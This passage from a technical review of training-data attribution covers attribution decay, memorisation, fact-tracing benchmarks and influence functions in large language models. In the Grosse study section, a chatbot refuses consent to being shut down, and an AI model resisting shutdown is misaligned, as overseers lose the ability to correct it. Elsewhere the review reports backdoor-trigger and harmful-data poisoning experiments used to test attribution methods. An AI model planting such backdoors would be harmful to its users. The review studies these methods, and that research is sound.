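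The deletion is exact in the sense that none of the remaining models was trained on the source. But it also switches off half the models, so the remaining ensemble differs from the one that training without the source would have produced. The radius includes the effect of losing those models, and it might shrink as the dataset grows partly because models trained on different halves of a larger dataset resemble each other more. To check whether the method itself caused the decay, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, and the decay appeared there too. It also persisted when they held the removed share of the data constant, and in models that respond to text prompts.

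The evidence is weaker for very large datasets and for completely unchanged images. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford extrapolated the trend to 100 million images, about 600 times their largest training set, and predicted differences too small to see. The trend was strong for pixel differences but not statistically significant for two of the four measures meant to reflect human perception. The 2026 study reports significant decay for both pixels and meaning. Dai and Gifford also looked for images that stayed identical whichever source they deleted, and found 14 among 3,731 digits made only of black and white pixels.

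### When many sources share responsibility

Dai argues that if deleting a source leaves the output unchanged, the source did not affect it. MIT quotes Dai as saying that if this is true of every source when deleted on its own, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This is a good answer to an artist who asks whether a particular image would exist without their paintings, because Dai and Gifford can show that the ensemble generates nearly the same image without those paintings.

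The sources may still have had an effect together. A model may need at least one of several near-duplicates without needing any particular one, and the three-point regression shows how this can produce decay. The table gives the change in the slope after removing points from a dataset of (1, 1), (2, 2) and some number of copies of (3, 6).

| Copies of (3, 6) | Remove one copy | Largest effect of any single removal | Remove all copies |
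|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.643 | −0.643, from (3, 6) | −0.643 |
| 10 | −0.0055 | +0.042, from (2, 2) | −0.947 |
| 100 | −0.000055 | +0.0044, from (2, 2) | −0.994 |

As the number of copies increases, the effect of removing any one point shrinks towards zero, while the effect of removing all the copies grows. With 100 copies, the copies keep the slope at almost exactly 2, but removing (2, 2) changes the slope more than removing any other single point. Removing points one at a time can therefore direct attention to the least duplicated data instead of the data that matter most.

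Near-duplicates can hide an example's influence even when the effect is averaged over many random training sets. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) considers the average difference between models trained with an example and models trained without it. If the data contain many near-duplicates of the example, both groups have probably seen some of them, so the measured effect of the example itself may be small.

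Dai and Gifford suspect, according to Kaptur, that the decay occurs because the training data contain the important features many times over, so the rest of the data can make up for any one deletion. They add that removing duplicates might therefore make a model's outputs easier to attribute. Kaptur's author, Paul Melcher, objects to press coverage that treats deleting a file as deleting a work. Other people's reproductions, crops and descriptions of a famous painting remain even after everything listed under the artist's name is deleted.

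Dai accepts much of this. In an interview for *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai said that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might still generate something like it from indirect traces in other images, and that without any artwork the model would not exist. The remaining disagreement is whether a source can share responsibility for an output that would have been the same without it.

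Removing several sources together would give better evidence about shared responsibility. The 2024 version did this only by grouping images by person or artist. The grammar experiment with EK-FAC did it for language models, and removing a large group of sentences lowered accuracy, although probably no single sentence was essential. For images, one could look for the smallest group of sources whose joint removal changes the output. A payment rule could also split credit between interchangeable sources, so decay alone does not determine what to pay for data.

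The study covers only diffusion models, and most of its evidence comes from an unusual architecture. MIT describes decay in large language models as an open question. The redundancy explanation would also apply to text, since web data repeat many facts and phrases. This gives a reason to expect decay in language models, but it doesn't measure it.

### Rare and memorised examples

Some examples have no substitutes in the training data. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how much each training example affected image classifiers' predictions. An example counts as memorised if the model tends to get its label right only when the example is in the training set. Some memorised images were mislabelled or unlike any other image, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images.

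Feldman and Zhang explain this by the "long tail" of natural data, which contain many rare types of object with only a few examples each. A model trained on only one photograph of an unusual type must rely on that photograph to recognise another object of the same type. For common types, the model can learn from other photographs.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) complicates the link between rarity and memorisation. The researchers trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings, each built from smaller parts by fixed rules, and made some rules rarer than others. About 6.4 billion strings were possible, so a model that followed the rules without copying would rarely reproduce a training string by chance. The models reproduced strings made of common parts first and strings with rare parts later, even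 when every training string was unique. The researchers found the same preference in models trained on images. They contrast this with several studies of language models, which found that unusual texts were over-represented among those the models had memorised.

The two findings do not directly contradict each other. Feldman and Zhang estimated whether a classifier needed a training example to get a label right, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured whether a generator reproduced one. A generator can learn common parts from thousands of other strings, so it might produce a particular string even without having trained on it. Exact reproduction therefore does not prove a large leave-one-out effect, which would require testing a model trained without the string.

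Even with attribution decay, a few outputs can also depend heavily on one source. Kaptur notes that, according to Dai and Gifford, production image models still generate near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford computed the radius for 100 images from most ensembles, but for only six from each of the two CIFAR ensembles trained on 50,000 images. Samples of that size would almost certainly miss such a rare event. A larger training set also doesn't reduce this dependence if the added data contain no substitute for the source. If only one web page gives a person's phone number, a model cannot learn the number from the rest of the web.

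## Tests in which the responsible data are known in advance

When only one document in the training data states a fact, a model that knows the fact almost certainly learned it from that document. Researchers can create this situation deliberately by planting data that teach a model something it could not learn elsewhere, such as an invented fact. They then check whether an attribution method ranks those data at the top. Researchers can also train one model on an ordinary corpus and a second on the same corpus with everything that shows a certain property removed. If only the first model has the property, the removed data probably taught it.

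Such a test needs a few training runs instead of hundreds, so researchers can use models with billions of parameters. But it measures how well a method retrieves the responsible documents, not how well it predicts a retrained model's behaviour. If 50 documents state the same invented fact, each may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, as near-duplicates do, yet a perfect score requires ranking all 50 above every other document. A search engine might find all 50 without using the model. Retrieval scores also don't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size.

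### Harmful examples, classes and backdoor triggers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with low-rank adaptation and tested three gradient-based methods: plain dot products, LiSSA, and DataInf, a faster approximation of the inverse Hessian. For comparison, they ranked examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations.

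In one task, 20 harmful requests and answers were mixed with harmless instructions. Fine-tuning Llama on a mixture that was 8% harmful raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.48%, while harmless data alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. In another task, the expected source was any training example from the same class as the query, such as a sentence expressing the same emotion. The last task used backdoors with trigger phrases such as "sudo mode", and the expected source was an example with the same trigger as the query. For Llama, the table gives the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example came from the expected group.

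| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
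| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

In the second row, a random choice would pick a harmful example 8% of the time, so 0.1% is far below chance. Harmless examples must have outranked the harmful ones for almost every query. This may be because a dot product favours examples with large gradients, whatever the query. Representation similarity did less well beyond the top result. With 8% harmful data, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama and only 16% for Mistral.

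The class tasks rest on a weaker assumption than the others, because an example from the query's class need not be the most influential one. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, many images of the query's own digit were harmful to the prediction.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has curvature in relatively few directions, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the curvature correction does almost nothing. This would explain why LiSSA and plain dot products gave nearly identical results. However, the few curved directions may matter most, because training gradients tend to lie in them. In a direction with curvature 1, with λ = 0.1, the correct multiplier is 0.91, while I/λ gives 10. They also illustrate the argument with simulated matrices, not the Hessian of a fine-tuned model.

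The second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. When the researchers computed scores at successive checkpoints, the gradient-based methods had low, unstable accuracy, while representation similarity stayed accurate throughout.

The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning each moved Llama's parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This is weak evidence against the formula, because an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what one would expect if their parameters had moved at right angles to each other.

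### Refusals and swapped facts in DATE-LM

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, mixed 66 to 97 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. In a second version, they made the unsafe conversations harder to find by adding a similar number of refusals of harmful requests, which look similar but teach the opposite. They scored each ranking of the training examples by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one.

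For Llama-3.2-1B, adding the refusals lowered EK-FAC's score from 0.609 to 0.334 and gradient cosine similarity's score from 0.686 to 0.510. WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses only the text, was almost unaffected (0.827 and 0.817). Cosine similarity generally did better than dot products, which fits the suspicion that large gradients distorted Li and colleagues' rankings.

A classifier can detect unsafe text without identifying which texts changed the model. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested the WildGuard classifier against LESS, which uses cosine similarity between gradients, by removing each method's 30 highest-ranked examples from the version without refusals and fine-tuning again. WildGuard was usually better at detecting unsafe examples, but removing LESS's choices led to a lower rate of severely unsafe answers than removing WildGuard's in all nine combinations of model and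 dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the rate fell from 40.7% to 27.3% with WildGuard and to 22.7% with LESS. Individual differences are noisy, though, and in one case the rate was higher after removing LESS's choices than before.

The choice of query had an even larger effect. The main tests used reference answers from held-out unsafe data as queries. With the model's own unsafe answers instead, LESS's score for Pythia-1B fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another. This is a serious problem in practice, because an investigator usually starts with something the model wrote.

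DATE-LM also tests whether methods can trace facts. In half of the training examples about each of 20 entities, Jiao and colleagues replaced the entity with a fixed wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft. The queries were held-out questions that the model consistently answered with the wrong entity. For Llama-3.2-1B, cosine similarity between gradients placed 58% of the supporting examples in the top 50 results, compared with 49% for EK-FAC and 24% for BM25. In versions of the task without swapped entities, BM25 often did better than the attribution methods.

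### Invented facts in the CATT benchmark

Earlier fact-tracing benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether BM25 beats influence functions, and they differed in too many ways to show why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that stated it.

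Their function task links new function names to fixed answers. For example, the function f2 returns v2 for every input. The researchers added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so the model could not have seen them before. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries had the form "The output of f2(67) is", and the documents never contained that wording or the queries' inputs.

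A harder version adds one distractor for every document. Each distractor copies the query's wording and has the same answer but is about a different function, so it should not help the model learn about f2.

The main experiments used 50 facts and between 1 and 50 documents per fact. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of those documents that appear in the top N results. The table gives the average over three fine-tuning runs, except for BM25, which does not use the model.

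| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
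| Random order | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Recall fell for both TRAK and EK-FAC as the number of documents per fact rose. TRAK's fall was partly due to its usual projection size, since it kept much more of its recall with a larger one. The models trained without distractors also saw each document fewer times as the number rose, because each trained for about 1,000 steps. They saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50.

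Representation similarity, the best method in Li and colleagues' tests, did almost no better than chance on CATT. In their tests, the examples that methods were expected to find shared a topic, task or trigger with the query. In CATT, the supporting documents look quite different from the query, while the distractors look almost identical to it.

A second task teaches rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to one queue and any other suitcase to another. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties. No gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32, while BM25 again scored 1.00.

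### How cross-entropy hides the answer

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting each document's score into contributions from its tokens. They found that the tokens containing the answer often contributed very little, and traced this to the training loss.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a token in a training document, and let f be its log-odds, as in TRAK. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−f)), with respect to f is −e^(−f) / (1 + e^(−f)), which equals −(1 − p). By the chain rule,

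**gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −f.**

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At p = 0.5 it is half as long as the log-odds gradient, and at p = 0.99 it is 1% as long. If the model has learned a fact well, it predicts the answer confidently in the training documents that state the fact. The answer token then contributes almost nothing to the score, while less predictable tokens keep most of their weight.

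A made-up document of 200 tokens shows how noise from other tokens can obscure the relevant signal. Suppose the answer token has p = 0.99 and a log-odds score of 10. Each of the other 199 tokens has p = 0.3 and a score of +1 or −1 at random, so their sum is typically about 14 in size. With cross-entropy, the answer contributes 0.1 and the other tokens add noise of about 10. With log-odds, the answer contributes 10 and the noise is about 14, so the signal is visible but unreliable. Averaging only the ten highest token scores gives (10 + 9) / 10 = 1.9, compared with 1.0 for a similar document without the answer.

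Yu and colleagues used log-odds gradients for the training documents and averaged the ten highest token scores. Together, these changes raised the average recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The plain dot product gained the most. On one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, its recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top tokens selected, 0.35 with only log-odds gradients, and 1.00 with both. The sorting rules remained difficult, and the best method, EK-FAC, reached an average recall of only 0.55.

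With distractors, some of the improvement came from correcting a bias towards short texts. The usual score divides by the number of tokens, and the distractors had about 12 tokens while the real documents had about 240. Summing the log-odds scores of all tokens, without dividing or selecting, already gave an average recall of 0.85 for dot products and 0.99 for EK-FAC.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* had also found, in its planted-backdoor test, that logits can work better than the loss, but it changed how the method measured the query. Yu and colleagues instead changed the training document's gradient by dropping the factor 1 − p, which the influence formula includes. Dropping the same factor had made the scores worse in Koh and Liang's logistic regression.

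These results may be compatible because a document's effect on the model changes during training. Once the model predicts the answer with 99% confidence, giving the document slightly less weight changes little, so the factor belongs in an estimate of that small change. The document had a stronger effect earlier, before the model had learned the answer, and the final gradient does not reflect this. TracIn should capture some of that earlier effect, but its average recall on the function task was only 0.21 before the correction. Its eight checkpoints may have come too late, since the training loss fell quickly.

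### A retraining check on FTRACE-TREX

Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark with about 1.56 million training examples, to test whether the log-odds correction also identifies data that matter to a retrained model. The benchmark's annotations list the examples that state each fact. The researchers chose 50 facts that mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed 11,522 examples, the number annotated for those facts, and fine-tuned the original model again. They repeated this with eight random seeds for the gradient-based methods and three for the other two removals.

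The table gives the resulting fall in accuracy, in percentage points. The corrected scores for EK-FAC and dot products also use only the ten highest token scores, which made little difference here.

| Removed examples | Annotated examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
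| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |
| Dot product, original | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 18% | 23 | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |

The correction improved all three gradient-based methods, so it helps with more than retrieving invented facts. Removing all the annotated examples, which state the facts, lowered accuracy by only 9 points (last row), while removing the examples chosen by corrected TRAK lowered it by 40, although these included only a quarter of the annotated ones. On this benchmark, a method could therefore retrieve the annotated examples perfectly and still miss most of the data the model needed.

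The unannotated examples appear to teach the model something more general, since removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds. Yu and colleagues found that some of these examples teach which answers are typical for a kind of question. Accuracy still fell about three times as much on the 50 chosen facts as on the other facts of the same kinds. On unrelated kinds of facts, it changed by at most 4 points.

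### Removing a pattern before pretraining

The tests above plant or label data for fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed data from a pretraining corpus. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They used an automatic parser to find the sentences containing each of four grammatical patterns, and for each pattern they trained a second model without those sentences. They also tested facts that link two entities, such as a country and its capital.

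The researchers kept only the queries that the full model answered correctly and the second model did not. For each query, they scored each of 5 million sampled training sentences by how much more it supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest models. Precision is the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the pattern.

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with and without the pattern in training | Precision, gradient cosine | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
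|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few / all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing / playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran / ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC had the highest precision for every pattern. TrackStar was slightly better for facts, but precision on them was at most 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore consider K-FAC the most consistent of the three. In a smaller comparison, the extra correction in EK-FAC hardly changed the rankings.

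A ranking with low precision can still be right. Many of the other sentences contained part of the pattern, and a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". In their grammar experiment, Dai and colleagues showed by retraining that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the highest-ranked sentences and retrain, so their test cannot distinguish useful indirect evidence from mere resemblance.

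Another of their comparisons suggests that resemblance explains some of the results. Precision was usually higher for queries the model had learned to answer from the removed sentences than for queries it had not learned, but the difference was small for the "himself" and "which girls" patterns. A method can therefore give high ranks to sentences containing a pattern even when the model has not learned the pattern from them.

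The data responsible for facts were hard to isolate. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and many that mentioned only one, but accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on the general corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia met the condition for inclusion. Models may answer some questions from general tendencies, such as which cities are common answers. Consistent with this, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both.

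Some of the rankings also reflected how the researchers scaled the gradients. They used cosine similarity, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. For Wikipedia facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Each model was trained only once, so the results do not show how much the rankings vary with training randomness.

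### What a win for BM25 means

BM25 found nearly all the supporting documents in CATT and had a precision of 100% for the "himself" pattern. It scores a text by the query words the text contains, giving more weight to rare words. In CATT, the name of each invented function appears in every document about that function and in no others. The sorting rules also use a separate set of property words for each kind of object. For the "himself" pattern, the two versions of a query differ only in the reflexive pronoun, so BM25 effectively searches for that word, and a reflexive pronoun defines the pattern.

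BM25 would return the same documents for a model that had never trained on them, so its success shows that word overlap is enough to pass those tests, not that BM25 measures influence. Small changes to a test can remove BM25's advantage. Swapping entities in DATE-LM made it the weakest method for all but one of the models. In their fact test, Sindlinger and colleagues used correct and incorrect sentences that differed only in the answer, so BM25 could not tell a sentence about both entities from one that merely mentioned the answer. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked sentences using only the correct version.

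That does not account for the failure of the gradient-based methods in CATT. The documents were the only source of the invented facts, so a method that ranked them no better than chance failed to trace the answer. The log-odds correction used the same trained models and succeeded on the function task, which shows that the gradients contained the necessary information.

Removal tests give a different result. On FTRACE-TREX, BM25 found 76% of the annotated examples, but removing the examples it chose lowered accuracy half as much as removing those chosen by the original EK-FAC. Park and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast between BM25 and TRAK on that benchmark. Keyword search is therefore good at finding training texts that state a fact, but the model may not have depended on those texts.

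## What influence functions have shown in large pretrained models

Retraining a model with billions of parameters for every set of removed documents would take too much compute, so researchers compute influence scores for one finished model and look for patterns in the highest-ranking documents. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that if a model answered by splicing together training texts, the top documents should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Top documents related to the answer only by theme would suggest that the model had learned something more general.

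Such patterns can make one explanation of a behaviour more plausible than another, but they cannot show that the model would have behaved differently without the documents. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a document may score highly because of some other feature it shares with the query. Even if the score is right, near-duplicates might make up for the document's removal.

### From shared words to shared themes

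*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first to apply the method to language models of this size. Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries were answers from a larger, fine-tuned chatbot. The scores can therefore suggest how a pretrained model became able to give an answer, but not why the chatbot gave that answer instead of another.

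Most of the analyses searched unfiltered text instead of only each query's best keyword matches. To decide how much text to search, the researchers extrapolated from the distribution of the highest influence scores. They estimated that for most queries, about 5 million random passages would contain ten that scored as high as the keyword search's top ten. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, which was only a fraction of the pretraining data.

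In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query, but no single passage dominated. Grosse and colleagues scored each passage by how much adding one copy of it would change the log-probability of the whole answer, so a score of 1 would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Among eight queries they plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. For an answer with a one-in-a-million probability, a score of 0.1 is less than 1% of the log-probability.

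The kind of text that ranked highest changed with model size. In one query, the chatbot refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, such as bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's example was a legal text about elevator clips, while the largest model's example was a text that worked through sums about numbers of friends. Size mattered less for simple facts, where for every model the top 100 passages often contained the answer.

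A test with translated queries gave a similar result. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for two English queries and scored them again with the queries translated into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers, but it was mostly in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. Computing scores only for the last layer, as several early tests did, would therefore miss much of this pattern.

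Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the chatbot copying a whole sentence in its ordinary answers. To check that the method could detect copying, they used six famous passages as queries, and the top results contained those passages. For answers in which the chatbot played a hostile AI, the largest model's top results were mostly articles about the dangers of AI. They took this as weak evidence that the chatbot was imitating such descriptions rather than planning. However, an ability to plan could come from so many texts that none of them would rank highly.

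### Sensitivity to word order

A researcher can also write a new passage and compute the effect of adding it to the training data. Grosse and colleagues did this after noticing that, for a query about the first US president, the most influential passages always mentioned the office before the name George Washington.

One experiment measured the influence of many versions of a sentence about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording the sentence made little difference to its influence score as long as the name came after the description. Putting the name first lowered the score considerably. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence changed almost nothing, so the remaining influence came from the name alone and not from its link to the office. Translations showed the same effect. One text scored 0.116 with English before Mandarin and 0.030 with the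 order reversed, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read and its upper layers predict the next words. If so, learning to predict a description from a name would not help the model predict the name from the description. This experiment is better controlled than reading a ranked list, because only the wording changes, but it tests the influence formula rather than training itself. They note that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes during training, which the formula cannot capture.

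### Agreement with a computable target

Because retraining would have taken too much compute, Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the small change to the finished model that the formula approximates. They compared the two on 500 training examples at a time, for several small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. In every case, EK-FAC scores agreed with the PBRF better than gradient dot products did. The passages that dot products ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

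For the language model, the PBRF was itself approximated through many steps of optimisation. The check also did not cover the three larger models, where the most interesting patterns appeared. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF reflects the effects of real training.

### Reasoning questions and factual questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models solve mathematical problems by recalling answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

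Documents that stated the answer were much more common at the top of the rankings for factual questions than for reasoning questions. For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were partly different and more obscure, so the drop from 55% to 30% can't be attributed to model size.

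Many of the top documents for the reasoning questions showed how to solve that kind of problem. Documents that explained how to compute a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document's score for one reasoning question tended to predict its score for others of the same type, which was generally not true of factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents rather than looking up stored answers.

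Similar wording alone could also produce similar scores between questions. The researchers tested this with control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation, although the layout of the worked solutions seemed to explain part of the pattern. Complete answers may also have been scarce. In a random part of the 5 million documents, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one.

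The sample might also have missed rare documents that strongly affected reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the arithmetic was very simple. They ran one retraining check, on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the most influential fine-tuning documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This result supports the method but not the conclusion about pretraining.

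### TrackStar and a search of a whole corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They scored all 365 million passages in C4, about 160 billion tokens, rather than a sample. Their queries were 5,415 facts, written as sentences for the model to complete.

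Their method, TrackStar, turns each training passage and each query into a short vector in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers. For a query, count only the loss on the answer.
2. Divide each entry of the gradient by √V, where V is the optimiser's estimate of that entry's average squared value. This stops parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
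3. Project the result at random to 65,536 numbers, using separate projections for each layer's inputs and outputs, as in LoGra.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a stand-in for the Hessian built from these projected gradients.
5. Scale the vector to length 1.

The vector before scaling is

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (g_z / √V),

where P is the random projection. The score is the cosine of the angle between G(z) and G(q). Without the scaling, the dot product of the two vectors would have the familiar form of one gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and another gradient. With it, the score no longer estimates how far the loss would change.

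The unusual part is R, which mixes two matrices:

R = μ R_query + (1 − μ) R_train.

R_query comes from the gradients of the queries and the other term from those of the training passages, with μ = 0.99 for C4. The queries use a limited set of sentence templates, so their gradients share large components. Including R_query reduces these components. Without it, many of the top results would merely resemble the template.

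To measure how much each step helped, Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. The score for each query was 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, and they averaged this over all queries, so a perfect score is 1. Projected gradients alone scored 0.064, and scaling them to length 1 raised this to 0.266. Adding either the optimiser correction or an ordinary R gave about 0.3, and adding both did no better. The mixed R raised the score to 0.365.

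TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 incorrect candidates, as in earlier tests, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. A method that does well on a small benchmark can therefore fail on a realistic search.

### Stating a fact and influencing it

Chang and colleagues distinguish passages that state a fact from passages that affect whether the model predicts it. They measured the effect as in the tests of LoRIF, by training the finished model for one more step, but on a single retrieved passage. For each query, they averaged the change in the probability of the correct answer over the top ten passages. The table gives both measures. Gecko is a model that compares the meanings of texts, and gradient cosine is TrackStar without R.

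| Method | Finding the fact, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Finding the fact, C4 | Change in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding a passage in C4 that states a given fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's probability of producing the fact 2.5 times as much. On Wikipedia, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52%, less than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

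Many of TrackStar's top passages contained only part of the fact being traced. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the entities. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The model may have based its answer, Addis Ababa, on the kind of name. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave the writer's birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast listing for a query about where Cadillac was founded.

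Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of the model's answers that were marked wrong and found passages supporting 28.5% of them, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. For most of the other mistakes, the top passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

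However, as in the tests of DABGO, this measure of influence favours methods based on gradient products. Both the measure and TrackStar's scores describe only the finished model, so they can miss the effect passages had early in training. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason fewer of the top passages stated the most common facts.

The removal experiment on FTRACE-TREX is stronger evidence for the distinction, because removing the labelled examples affected the model less than removing those chosen by corrected gradient scores. The gap may be smaller in better models, since TrackStar more reliably found passages that state the fact as Chang and colleagues increased the model's size and the amount of training.

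### Sampling, interpretation and the final checkpoint

The three studies differ most in how much of the training data they searched and how many queries they used.

| Study | Largest model | Training text searched | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million passages | Dozens, chosen by the researchers |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million documents | 80 per model |
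| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | All 365 million passages | 5,415 facts |

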